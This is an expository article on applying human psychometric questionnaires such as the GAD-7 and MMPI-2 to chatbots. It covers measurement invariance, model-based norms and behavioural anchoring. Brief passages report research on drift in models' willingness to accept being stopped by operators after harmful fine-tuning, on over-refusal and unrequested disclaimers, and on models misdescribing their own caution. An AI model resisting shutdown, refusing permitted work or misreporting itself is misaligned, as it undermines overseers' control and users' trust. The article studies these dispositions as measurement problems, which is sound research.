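The statistical model assumes a single trait drives the answers to all the items. In a chatbot, a second influence could be its willingness to claim any inner experience at all. A chatbot that readily says it has feelings may score high on both anxiety and joy. The response bias described in the previous section is another influence if it differs between chatbots.

The equations also assume that answers are independent once the trait level is fixed. If two patients are equally anxious, their answers to the fourth item should not help predict their answers to the fifth. But when a model answers the items in one conversation, it generates its fifth answer from text that includes the fourth. Asking each item in a separate chat prevents this, but a role description repeated in every chat can still shift all the answers in the same direction, and that shift looks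 like a trait in the data.

A third requirement is that the probability of a higher answer rises with the trait. It might not if safety training changes a chatbot's answers when the distress becomes severe, so that it admits to mild worry but denies being afraid that something awful might happen. That example is conjecture, but Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found a related failure in older models. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, they gave a 60-item personality questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Answers to items keyed in opposite directions should move in opposite directions. With each item in a new chat, GPT-4's did so only to a limited extent, and the other two models' didn't. After rescoring, some items therefore moved in the opposite direction from the rest.

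Finally, anyone who compares two groups assumes that a and s are the same in both.

### Levels of measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the name for this last condition. In its general form, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, take from earlier work on people, respondents with the same trait level must have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. Researchers often test it with a simpler, linear model of each item:

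answer = intercept + loading × θ + noise

The loading plays the part of the discrimination. The intercept is the average answer at a trait level of 0, so a high intercept corresponds to low severities. Invariance comes in levels, each of which adds a demand to the one before:

- **Configural invariance:** the same items belong to the same trait in both groups.
- **Metric invariance:** the loadings are also equal, so a difference of one unit in the trait changes each answer by the same amount.
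- **Scalar (or strong) invariance:** the intercepts are also equal, so respondents with the same trait level have the same average answer.
- **Strict invariance:** the amount of noise in each item is also equal.

Metric invariance is enough for comparing how a trait correlates with other things in two groups, but using the same cutoff also requires equal intercepts. Suppose that all seven GAD-7 items have a loading of 0.6 in both people and models, but an intercept of 0.5 in people and 1.5 in models. At a trait level of 0, a person averages 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 points and a model averages 7 × 1.5 = 10.5. With a cutoff of 10, only the model screens positive, even though both have the same level of anxiety. A person would need a trait level of about 1.5 to average 10 points, while a model would average 10 at a trait level slightly below 0.

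Equal intercepts don't guarantee that a cutoff makes the same errors in both groups. Suppose people and models at some trait level both average 8 points, but their totals vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1 in people and 3 in models. If the totals follow a bell curve, about 2% of the people and 25% of the models would reach a cutoff of 10. Sensitivity and specificity would therefore differ between the groups, so a cutoff needs strict invariance to have the same error rates in both.

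Tests of invariance can also miss a shift that all the items share, because they detect items that behave differently from the rest of the scale, such as one that is unusually easy for a model to endorse. In the example with unequal intercepts, every intercept has shifted by the same amount, so a model with intercepts of 1.5 and a trait level of 0 gives the same answers, on average, as a model with intercepts of 0.5 and a trait level of 1.67. The seven items alone can't separate these two cases, just as they can't separate anxiety from a steady response bias. Passing an invariance test is therefore necessary for using a human cutoff on models, but not sufficient.

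### An item in people and in GPT-4

Models have mostly failed at the lower levels. Sühr and colleagues (2026) work through one personality item from a scale of open-mindedness, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, and its loadings on the other four traits were all below 0.3. Because the answers are standardised, the trait explains 0.60², or 36%, of their variance.

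The researchers then gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times. The item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6% of the variance in answers to the item. Its loading on neuroticism was almost as high, at 0.24. The researchers excluded 18 of the 60 items from the analysis because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each of them every time.

This is a clear failure of metric invariance, but the two loadings describe different kinds of variation. The human loading describes differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 loading describes differences between 100 runs of one model under one prompt, which come from random sampling of its words. If one person took the test 100 times, the differences between their attempts probably wouldn't reveal the five traits either. The result rules out treating repeated runs as a sample of respondents with human-like personalities.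 It can't show how the item behaves across different models, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

When Sühr and colleagues ran the questionnaire without personas in their 2023 study, the answers varied too little, even at higher temperatures, for a factor analysis, which identifies groups of items that vary together. They therefore gave each model 100 short personas, such as a person who loves to hike, or fixed the first answer at different points on the scale and let the conversation continue from there. People's answers form five groups of items, one for each trait. None of the three models reproduced the five groups under any of these set-ups, which is a failure at the configural level.

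Similar average scores would not have made the comparison between models and people valid. On the same questionnaire, human averages lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, near the midpoint. Respondents who ignore the items also score near the midpoint, because the keying is balanced. Sühr and colleagues argue that the claim that models share a human trait should be tested in a way that it could easily fail, and comparing averages this close to the midpoint doesn't do that.

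### One component behind 45 questionnaires

Differences between models better match differences between people. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item per request. The questionnaires covered personality, values, wellbeing and emotion. Four of them measure symptoms of anxiety, depression or general distress, but the GAD-7 was not included.

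For each questionnaire, the researchers computed one summary score per model, weighting the items by how strongly they varied together. They then looked for dimensions shared by the 45 summaries. One component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the summaries, and the next largest for 12.0%. The summaries leave out much of the detail within each questionnaire, so this doesn't mean that one dimension explains almost half of the variance in the raw answers. 47.1% is still a large share for instruments as different as a mindfulness questionnaire and a scale measuring the need for firm answers. Both correlated with the component at above 0.9 in absolute value.

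Plisiecki and colleagues found that items about bodily symptoms and emotional distress tended to correlate positively with the component. Asking the models to answer as a typical human reduced disagreement between them on many items, and a score built from those items correlated with the component at 0.86. Some of that correlation is built in, because the score and the component come from the same set of answers. Three psychology students provided more independent evidence by rating 289 items without knowing the hypothesis or seeing the models' answers. Models high on the component agreed more with items about inner life and less with socially desirable ones, and each association held when the analysis controlled for the other property.

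Together, the six properties that the students rated explained 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component. The direction of keying was not one of the six, and response bias may account for some of the remaining variation.

This component is likely to affect scores on a symptom scale. "Feeling nervous, anxious or on edge" describes an inner experience and is also undesirable. A model at the high end of the component would tend to agree with the item for both reasons, whether or not anything about the model resembles anxiety in particular. But this prediction doesn't hold for every item. Some of the items with the strongest negative relationships to the component are about worry and loneliness.

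The clinical scales in the study also lost some of their internal structure. The DASS-21 is meant to measure depression, anxiety and stress separately, but among the 40 models that answered all of its items, a standard procedure for counting dimensions found only one. These three overlap in people too, and 40 respondents are few for detecting a second dimension, so the result only suggests that models blur the distinction. Missing answers are also a problem, as only 9 of the 50 models answered every item of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory.

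Developers do not seem to have deliberately set a model's position on the component. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4-Pro, also from OpenAI, scored −10.34, the lowest of all. A buyer comparing the two on an anxiety scale might see a large difference that mostly reflects differences in self-description.

### Answers that are too regular

Other studies test how well models simulate people. A researcher describes a person, asks the model to answer as that person would, and compares the results with a real survey. In self-report the model answers as itself, and a model could be poor at one task and acceptable at the other. The simulation studies are still relevant because a chatbot that has accepted the role of therapy client may be doing something closer to simulation than to self-report.

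In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) used 14 questions about computer and phone skills that 6,245 Korean adults had answered. They had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b answer as 1,300 invented Koreans whose age, education, region and sex matched the population. Using the Rasch model, a simpler model related to the equations above in which every item has the same discrimination, they estimated the item values from the real adults' answers and then checked how well the simulated answers fitted those values.

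The main check, called infit, compares the irregularity in the answers with the amount the statistical model predicts. A value of 1 means the two match, and a value below 0.70 means the answers are too predictable. For the simulated people, 12 of the 14 items fell below 0.70. For the real adults, infit ranged from 0.80 to 1.27. The simulated people's skill levels also varied too little, with a spread 62% as wide as the real adults' for computers and 73% as wide for phones.

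Most of the missing spread was at the bottom. On the computer items, real adults chose the lowest answer 21.5% of the time, and simulated adults 0.2%. Adding relevant facts to the descriptions helped only a little. When a description stated that the person had not used the internet in the past month, the model chose the lowest answer for 17% of the computer items, compared with 78% for real adults who had said the same. The model usually chose the second-lowest answer instead.

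With a habit like that, a simulated patient that answered "several days" wherever a healthy person would answer "not at all" would score 7 on the GAD-7 instead of 0. Nobody has tested whether the habit carries over to symptom scales, but the zeros that ChatGPT produced under a neutral interviewer suggest that it doesn't apply to self-report.

Cronbach's alpha did not reveal any of this. It was 0.94 for the simulated people on both sets of items, about the same as for the real people. The item variances and the variance of the total score had shrunk by similar proportions, which leaves alpha almost unchanged.

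Alpha rises in other data, such as those in *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026). The study had 37 models answer 68 questions about work as real Lithuanian employees, using profiles with details such as the employees' age and job. The models' answers covered a narrower range of the scale than the employees' own. Among the pairs of related subscales, 67% were too similar to count as separate in the models' answers, compared with 33% in the employees'. For 10 of the 37 models, the grouping of items on a work engagement questionnaire matched the human grouping no better than chance.

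*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a follow-up with 47 models, reports a median alpha of 0.88 for the subscales, against 0.81 in the employees. The average correlation between items was 0.36 in the models and 0.22 in the employees, and the largest single dimension accounted for 49% of the variance in the models and 28% in the employees. In 5 of 10 product lines, the latest release resembled the employees less than an earlier release did, and in none did it resemble them clearly more.

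### How a model can appear to have several disorders

The chatbots in the PsAIch sessions crossed cutoffs on several scales at once, which the researchers described as overlapping syndromes. An experiment on prediction suggests how this pattern can arise without several separate conditions.

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires on topics such as empathy, mood, loneliness and life satisfaction. They showed a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to answer the other six as that student. They repeated this for every student and every questionnaire, then compared the correlations between scales in the model's answers with those in the students' answers.

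Larger models reproduced the pattern of correlations well but exaggerated it. If loneliness and low mood went together in the students, they also went together in the predictions. Hsu and colleagues measure the exaggeration with a slope, where 1 means that the model's correlations are as strong as the students' and a higher value means that they are stronger. Among models trained to follow instructions, the slope was 0.52 at the smallest size and between 1.35 and 1.53 at 7 to 14 billion parameters.

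Part of this exaggeration could come from random error in the students' answers, which makes human correlations look weaker than they are. A model that didn't reproduce the error would then seem to exaggerate them. Psychologists correct for this by dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. For example, two scales that correlate at 0.6 and each have a reliability of 0.8 would correlate at 0.75 without error. After this correction, the slopes in models with at least 7 billion parameters fell to between 1.19 and 1.39, still above 1. Hsu and colleagues note that an earlier study found corrected slopes near 1, so the amount of real exaggeration may depend on the models and the scales.

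The students' questionnaires included no screen for a disorder, so the consequence for clinical scales is an inference. If two scales correlate at 0.5 in people, someone who scores 2 standard deviations above average on the first will, on average, score 1 above on the second. If a model raises the correlation to 0.7, it will predict a score 1.4 above average for the same person. If the second scale's cutoff is 1.2 standard deviations above average, the model's prediction is above the cutoff, while the average score of people like this one is below it.

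The therapy conversation in the PsAIch sessions may have had the same effect as the student's answers. A chatbot has learned from human writing that anxious people are often also depressed, ashamed and sleepless, so it can fill in a depression scale to match an anxious character. A positive depression screen then adds little information to a positive anxiety screen, and twenty questionnaires from one conversation give far fewer than twenty independent findings. Anxiety and depression also occur together in people, but a psychiatrist who diagnoses both has checked each against its own criteria.

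Hsu and colleagues also measured how the models' internal activity differed between prompts describing a high scorer and prompts describing a low scorer on each of 16 subscales. In the largest instruction-trained model, the similarities between these differences matched the correlations between traits in the students fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.66. The match was close to zero in all seven models without that training, although the largest of them also exaggerated the correlations in its answers. The internal pattern therefore can't fully explain the exaggeration, and the researchers don't claim that it causes it. The pattern does suggest that some models have learned how human traits relate to each other, beyond matching similar wording, but a model can know this without having the traits.

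### The case for human constructs in models

Serapio-García and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, they argue that personality tests can give reliable and valid scores for some models under specific prompts. They found the strongest evidence for this in larger models trained to follow instructions. They also showed that a prompt can shift a model's personality scores in a chosen direction.

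Their result is consistent with the points above. They varied the scores by having the models answer under many different descriptions of a person, and a capable model will turn the same description into similar answers on two questionnaires. This form of validity is useful to anyone who wants a chatbot to play a consistent character. But it shows that the scores track the description, and a cutoff for the model itself would require scores that track something that remains without the description. Agreement between two questionnaires given to models also doesn't show that either has the same intercepts in models as in people.

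In *Assessment and manipulation of latent constructs in pre-trained language models*, Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues (2024) adapted the GAD-7, the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and a measure of sense of coherence, the feeling that life is understandable, manageable and meaningful. They tested 88 publicly available models, including simple ones that can't hold a conversation.

Such models can't fill in a form, so the researchers turned each item into an inference problem. In an example from the coherence measure, the model estimates how strongly "People whom I counted on disappointed me" implies "It always happened to me". Other versions replace "always" with words such as "rarely" or "often", and "disappointed" with words such as "failed" or "supported". A model gets a more pessimistic score if it estimates that being disappointed strongly implies always being disappointed. The researchers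 adjust the estimates for how common each word is, then combine them into a score for the item.

The researchers report that anxiety and depression scores rose and fell together across models, as they do in people, and that the scores changed with training. They trained models on 200 sentences expressing a depressive mood, expecting the scores to rise, and on 280 sentences expressing a strong sense of coherence, expecting them to fall. As a control, they trained models on hateful text to check that negative text in general didn't have the same effect as the depressive sentences. They conclude that models show constructs like anxiety and depression that fit theories about people and respond to similar remedies.

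The training experiments have a strength that studies of people lack. By one definition that Sühr and colleagues favour, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Researchers can't ethically make people depressed to check the second condition, but they can retrain a model. The experiments are weaker on the first condition. Reuben and colleagues treat the models trained on depressive sentences as their gold standard for depression, the role that a clinician's diagnosis plays in people. They show that gloomy training text leads to gloomier inferences, but they assume, without testing it, that this change counts as depression.

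Even if the constructs are accepted, this work provides no cutoff, because its scores don't run from 0 to 21. The differences between answers in the researchers' worked example are also very small. The adjusted values for eight frequency words lie between 0.120 and 0.131, where 0.125 would mean no preference. The correlation between anxiety and depression is weak evidence for separate constructs, since a shared tendency like the one Plisiecki and colleagues found would also produce it.

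### Whether models form a population

Tests of invariance compare two groups of respondents, and the studies above form the language-model group in different ways. A hundred runs of GPT-4 differ through random sampling. A hundred personas differ because the researcher wrote them differently, and the results reflect how the model portrays variation among people. Fifty products differ in their training data, size and instructions. A loading estimated from one of these groups is weak evidence about the others, so the claim that an item "works in language models" is incomplete without a description of the group tested.

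Only the third kind of group is much use for judging whether one product is more anxious than another. But Sühr and colleagues point out that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from a few common ancestors. Counting every adaptation as a separate respondent overstates the number of independent respondents. The models may also fall into distinct types, such as programming tools and companions, for which the items work differently. In that case, measurement invariance could fail between two groups of models as easily as between models and people.

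The sample is also small for the number of questions. Analyses of this kind usually need hundreds of respondents, and Plisiecki and colleagues had 50 models for questionnaires with up to 100 items. They had to use a simpler method wherever the items outnumbered the models with complete answers. Adding models is harder than recruiting people, because few developers train large models from scratch.

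Human populations change slowly enough for norms to last for years, but a developer can replace a model within months, and the replacement may have been trained on published discussions of the same questionnaire. Sühr and colleagues doubt that researchers can define a stable population of models under these conditions, and suggest that measuring models may require methods that don't depend on one.

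That doubt is reasonable for claims about language models in general, but it doesn't rule out narrower ones. Someone who lists 50 products by name and version and tests them all has tested a complete group and doesn't need to treat it as a sample of a larger one. The results can describe how those products differ on a set of items, provided the items work the same way in all of them.

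## Building norms from language models

Model-specific norms, the first proposed replacement for human cutoffs, are reference distributions built from language models' results instead of people's. Some show how unusual a model is compared with other models, while others show how much it has changed from its own results under standard conditions.

### How MindShift built its norms

In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) built cross-model norms for the MMPI-2, an inventory of personality and mental disorder with 567 true-or-false statements. They used its 15 content scales, which include Anxiety, Depression, Anger and Low Self-Esteem, because the main clinical scales each mix several traits. They also kept three validity scales.

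Each model answered as 100 personas from a dataset of chat characters. One persona is a vegetarian who likes swimming and has just started a job in advertising design. For every statement, the model received an unfinished first-person text that described the persona and ended just before the word "true" or "false", which the model then supplied. Each request used temperature zero and covered only one statement, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

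The researchers then repeated the test, adding a passage about one trait to each persona description. Each scale had three passages, which described the opposite of the trait, a weak form of it and a strong form. The strong passage for depression, for example, mentions pessimism, tears and persistent guilt. Pairing each of the 45 passages with each of the 100 personas gave 4,500 extended descriptions, and each model answered the test under all of them.

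Vasiliuk and colleagues pooled the answers from 41 models, with and without the extra passages. They used each scale's pooled mean and standard deviation to compute T-scores, which give the reference group a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. They rejected human norms because people's and models' average scores differ too much. The paper gives the pool size as 135,000, but at 4,500 descriptions per model that would be 30 models, not 41, so it is unclear which models the norm is based on.

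Including the extra passages also changes what a score of 50 means, because much of the reference group had instructions to be depressed, fearful or angry. An ordinary answer looks calm by comparison. When run without those passages, most models scored below 50 on Depression. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 42, which counts as a decrease in the study's bands.

### What following a persona shows

Vasiliuk and colleagues conclude that the inventory is "a valid tool for assessing personality traits in large language models". Their main evidence is that in large instruction-trained versions of Qwen 2 and Llama 3, strong passages moved the matching score in the expected direction 98% to 100% of the time, and opposite passages did so 95% to 97% of the time. Results were slightly worse in smaller models and models without instruction training. Cronbach's alpha was mostly around 0.8, similar to its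 value in people.

These results show that the models can interpret the items well enough to answer as the character described. An actor who has read the script could do the same, and nobody would diagnose the actor from the performance. The study has no unprompted scores, because even its baseline answers came from personas. The respondents within each model were also personas, so a high alpha shows only that the model portrays them consistently.

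Vasiliuk and colleagues replaced the human mean and standard deviation but kept a human limit for deciding which answers to trust. They treated models as untrustworthy if they scored above 80, the customary limit for people, on VRIN, a validity scale that measures contradictory answers to related statements. Alpha was poor above 80, which gives the limit some support in models, but it had already begun to fall above 60.

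The researchers also excluded Falcon 7B Instruct, which answered "true" 96% of the time. Changing the reference group doesn't remove a response bias, and Falcon's scores, which are still in the results table, show what near-constant agreement looks like on model norms. It scored 59 on Depression, 62 on Anger and low on two validity scales that detect favourable self-presentation. The version of Qwen2.5-72B without instruction training has almost the same profile, differing from Falcon by no more than five points on any of the 18 scales. Qwen may also have agreed with nearly everything, and a reader would need to rule that out before taking its Anger score of 59 as a sign of anger.

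Outside the questionnaires, models with higher Depression scores changed their answers more often when the researchers switched between polite and rude wordings of the same quiz questions, with a correlation of 0.78. A second set of questions did not show this pattern. The reported p-value implies a sample of only about 11 models, and the researchers had 18 scales in which to find a correlation, so the result is worth following up but is not yet evidence that the scale measures depression.

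### Choosing the models

Anyone who builds cross-model norms must first decide which models to include. *PhyloLM* (2024), a study of family relationships between language models, reports that developers add a few hundred models a day to one public repository. A random sample from it would consist largely of adaptations that hardly anyone uses. A panel of famous products would be more relevant to the public, but weighting them equally would still count a little-used chatbot as much as ChatGPT. Researchers could instead weight models by their number of users, as a population survey gives more weight to larger groups.

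The right panel of models depends on the question. Someone choosing between companionship apps needs norms from those apps, with their own system prompts, while a developer of programming tools needs a different panel. Most existing panels consist of the models the researcher had available. Cacioli also warns that thresholds from the 20-model confidence study will shift as the sample grows.

The choice of comparison panel can change a chatbot's T-score substantially. Suppose a chatbot scores 8 on the GAD-7. In an invented panel of recent commercial assistants with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, its T-score is 50 + 10 × (8 − 2) / 3 = 70. In a second panel that adds older models and companionship apps, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 4, so its T-score is 55. The same answers are highly unusual in the first panel and close to average in the second.

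### Fifty models with the information of fifteen

Models from the same family can't count as fully independent respondents. *PhyloLM* could recover known families from outputs alone, by comparing the words that models produce in the same contexts. MindShift's profiles also clustered by family, although instruction training moved models away from versions of the same family that hadn't received it.

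Survey statisticians correct for this kind of resemblance when they interview several people in each household. For N models in families of k, with a correlation of ρ between the scores of models in the same family, the effective number of independent models is

N / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For 50 models in ten families of five, with a correlation of 0.6 within each family, the effective sample size is 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 50 / 3.4, or about 15. The next table compares this panel with some alternatives. The last column gives the 95% margin of error that uncertainty about the panel's mean adds to every T-score.

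| Panel | Models | Effective number | Margin in T-score points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models | 50 | 50 | ±2.8 |
| Ten families of five | 50 | 14.7 | ±5.1 |
| Ten families of six | 60 | 15.0 | ±5.1 |
| Twelve families of five | 60 | 17.6 | ±4.7 |

With ten families of five models, adding another version to each family improves the norm very little. Adding two new families brings in the same number of models and helps considerably more. With the original ten families, a model's T-score of 60 could easily be 55 or 65, even before allowing for uncertainty about the standard deviation. The corresponding margin for the German GAD-7 norms, which are based on 2,519 people, is about ±0.4.

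The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption, and the true value probably varies between families and traits. Shao and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly identical profiles on personality and moral scales, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite clearly differed. A researcher should therefore estimate the correlation from the panel's own scores. Even 15 may be too high, because families also resemble one another. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that newer models learn partly from text that older models wrote.

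Collecting more answers from each model can't make up for a small number of model families. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term "pseudoreplication" for treating repeated answers from one model as if they came from separate participants. MindShift's thousands of persona descriptions per model show precisely how that model answers under those descriptions, but they don't add models to the reference group. For studies of only a few independent models, the workflow recommends limiting conclusions to the models tested.

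### The default prompt and the expiry date

A norm also needs a standard way of giving the test, and researchers disagree about what that should be. *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, a review by Haoran Ye and colleagues, distinguishes between treating a model as a single respondent, tested under its default settings, and treating it as a population that can produce many characters. The single-respondent approach measures how the model usually describes itself, while the population approach measures how much its self-descriptions can vary. MindShift's norms are closer to the population approach, so they would be a poor reference for a chatbot that answers as itself.

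Even within one approach, the choice of prompt is hard to justify. Vasiliuk and colleagues report that 90% to 95% of answers stayed the same across similar prompts, but they say which variations a tester should accept is still an open question. Norm developers can avoid part of this problem by publishing a separate table for each named condition, such as a neutral interview or an emotional-support conversation. Testers would then use the table that matches their test conditions.

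The norm may soon be out of date. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that evidence of reliability "expires with each new version", because an update can change a model's answers to the same prompts. The change isn't always large. The same paper cites GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose personality scores stayed stable for about four months across two versions. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which compared the default personalities of successive chatbots on 40 traits, found larger differences between versions of ChatGPT than between versions of Gemini or Claude. The largest differences averaged 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for each of the others.

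A fixed renewal date would therefore suit some products better than others. A safer rule is to retest whenever a developer changes a model, and to rebuild the norm when enough of the panel has changed. Open-weight models are useful there because researchers can keep the original files and retest them years later. If the scores of those unchanged models shift, the testing procedure must have changed.

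Rebuilding the norm can hide trends, however. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) looked for trends by relating models' personality and social desirability scores to their release dates, using results from tests with different set-ups. Suppose a better-controlled study found that GAD-7 totals were rising by two points a year across all products. If researchers renewed the norm every year, the average model would always have a T-score of 50, and the rise would not show. To see it, they would have to keep the raw scores or the old norm.

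### Unusual does not mean unwell

Shao and colleagues instead compared their nine models with people. They used the public results of 603,322 people who had completed the same 50-item personality questionnaire, and expressed each model's score as a number of human standard deviations from the human mean. The models and people overlapped most on extraversion. On agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect, the models generally scored higher than people and their scores varied less. The largest differences were in conscientiousness and emotional stability.

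Shao and colleagues present this as a description and don't assume that the items measure the same thing in models and people. It still shows how narrow a part of the human range the models occupy. When scores lie close together, norms based on models magnify small differences. In an extreme case, the neutral interviews in *When AI Takes the Couch* produced 24 GAD-7 totals of 0 and one total of 1, which gives a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.2. By that norm, the session with a total of 1 has a T-score of 98, although it differs from the others by a single answer of "several days".

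A percentile would avoid the absurd number, but it would still only show that the session was unusual. A T-score of 70 in a cross-model norm also shows only that a model is unusual for the panel. It doesn't show that the model is unwell, or even that a high score is a problem. A model that described severe distress would score 50 if every other model in the panel described the same distress, while one that admitted to occasional worry could score far above 70 if all the others denied every symptom.

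A larger panel of models would give a more precise average but could not show where illness begins, because no group of models has a diagnosis. MindShift nevertheless adopts both the T-scale and its human interpretation. It labels scores above 70 as high and describes extreme scores as usually indicating pathological traits and reduced adaptability, though nothing in its panel supports that description. For a threshold to show more than that a score is rare, it would need to be linked to an independent outcome, such as harmful behaviour in tasks.

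A more basic problem, according to Ye and colleagues' review, is that the right reference population for language models is still undefined. Researchers usually report raw scores without context, borrow human norms, or compare whichever models they happened to test. Ye and colleagues leave open whether traditional norms can apply at all when a prompt can reshape a model's profile and the population changes so quickly. A norm for a dated list of named products avoids this problem, but it can show only which of those products score unusually compared with the others.

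### Comparing a model with itself

Comparing a model with its own baseline avoids the problem of defining a population. The tester needs only to decide how large a change must be before random variation becomes an unlikely explanation. Clinical psychologists face the same question when a patient's score falls after therapy, and many of them use the reliable change index. *The Duration-Adjusted Reliable Change Index* explains that this index uses an instrument's measurement error to find the smallest difference that would be unlikely without a real change. At the usual 95% level, the threshold is

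1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − reliability)

The last two factors give the error in one score, and √2 allows for error in both the first and second scores. With the retest reliability of 0.83 from the original GAD-7 study, the threshold is 3.7 points using the German standard deviation and 6.5 using the British one. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service*, a study of a psychological therapy service, uses a threshold of 5 points.

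None of these thresholds applies to a chatbot, but a tester can measure a chatbot's random variation directly by repeating the test. Suppose a company wants to know whether an update has changed its chatbot's GAD-7 total. It uses five wordings of the prompt and starts six new conversations with each, for both the old version and the new one. Within each wording, the totals have a standard deviation of 2. The averages in this invented example are:

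| Prompt wording | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| B | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 4.6 | +1.6 |

If the company had run only one conversation per version, a change would have to reach 1.96 × √2 × 2, or about 5.5 points, to be reliable. With 30 conversations per version, the threshold for the average falls to 1.96 × 2 × √(2/30), or about 1.0, so the change of 1.6 is reliable for these five wordings. The evidence that the chatbot would change under other wordings is weaker, because the five changes range from 0 to 4. Treating the wordings as a sample raises the threshold to about 2.3 points, so the company could not yet claim a general change.

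*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applied this logic to safety-related answers, such as whether a model would accept being stopped by its operator. Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Kaplan first tested every configuration twice without changing anything. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval wrongly indicated a difference in 2 of 40 comparisons, matching the expected error rate of 5%. The smallest change the test could reliably detect on these questions ranged from about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings.

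Kaplan then trained versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of which was subtly harmful. When it reasoned before answering, the version trained on 75% harmful advice gave acceptable answers to the self-interest questions 1.2 points less often than a version trained only on correct advice, a difference well within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the difference was 30 points. A company that kept a baseline for only the reasoning mode would have missed the change. The experiment used two small models and deliberately harmful training, so it doesn't show how often ordinary updates have this effect, but it is a strong reason to keep a separate baseline for each setting that customers can choose.

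A stable total can also hide changes in individual answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, adapted the reliable change index to 2,000 exam questions, asking each one ten times per model version. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 percentage points between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but among the 952 questions on which a change was detectable, the newer version did reliably better on 34% and reliably worse on 28%. The study applied one error estimate to all questions, which is too lenient for those that a model answers correctly about half the time. For these, ten attempts per version can establish a change in the share of correct answers only if it is at least about 0.44. But 71% of the changes that Cacioli counted as reliable were at least 0.4, so many would probably pass a stricter test. Similarly, two versions of a model could both score 7 on the GAD-7, one by answering "several days"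 on every item, and the other by answering "nearly every day" on the two items about worry, "several days" on one other, and "not at all" on the rest.

Within-model norms are well suited to finding changes between versions, settings or kinds of conversation. A company could use them to check whether its chatbot describes more distress after an update, or after an hour of emotional conversation, and then look at what else has changed. But the baseline is only the model's own earlier scores. If a chatbot scores 15 both before and after an update, its score has not drifted, but the comparison gives no reason to call 15 healthy or ill.

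## Tying scores to what the model does

A cross-model norm can show that a score is rare, but a rare score may be harmless. Behavioural anchoring, the second proposed replacement for human cutoffs, interprets a score by measuring how it relates to what the model does in tasks. For people, the GAD-7's cutoff of 10 is based on diagnostic interviews. Nobody can diagnose a chatbot this way, but a tester can observe whether it abandons a task, berates itself in front of a user or gives bad advice. If such failures were more common at totals of 8 or more on some questionnaire, 8 would be a useful threshold, whatever the questionnaire originally measured.

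This works only if models' answers about themselves predict what they do. In most studies so far, they have predicted it poorly.

### Self-report and behaviour in separate conversations

*The Personality Illusion* (2025), by Pengrui Han, Rafal Kocielnik and colleagues, compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their choices in behavioural tasks. The questionnaires covered the Big Five, a set of broad traits that includes extraversion and neuroticism. The models' answers formed coherent profiles, but these did not predict their choices. The limits of the questionnaires may explain this result. Broad traits predict particular actions weakly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, and a vocabulary developed for people may miss the ways models differ.

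To test the second possibility, Contreras (2026) wrote a questionnaire for models, described in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Its 300 items describe habits, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, rather than feelings. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras identified five groups of items whose answers varied together and kept the 100 items that fitted these groups best.

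For the behavioural side, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each from every model. Three language models acted as judges and rated all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

| Trait | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and judge models | People and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
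| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The correlations in the first column average 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. That is far below the maximum of 0.55 to 0.78 that any questionnaire could reach given the noise in people's ratings. Guardedness is the clearest failure. Raters saw stable differences in how cautious the models were, but the models' self-descriptions did not track them. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

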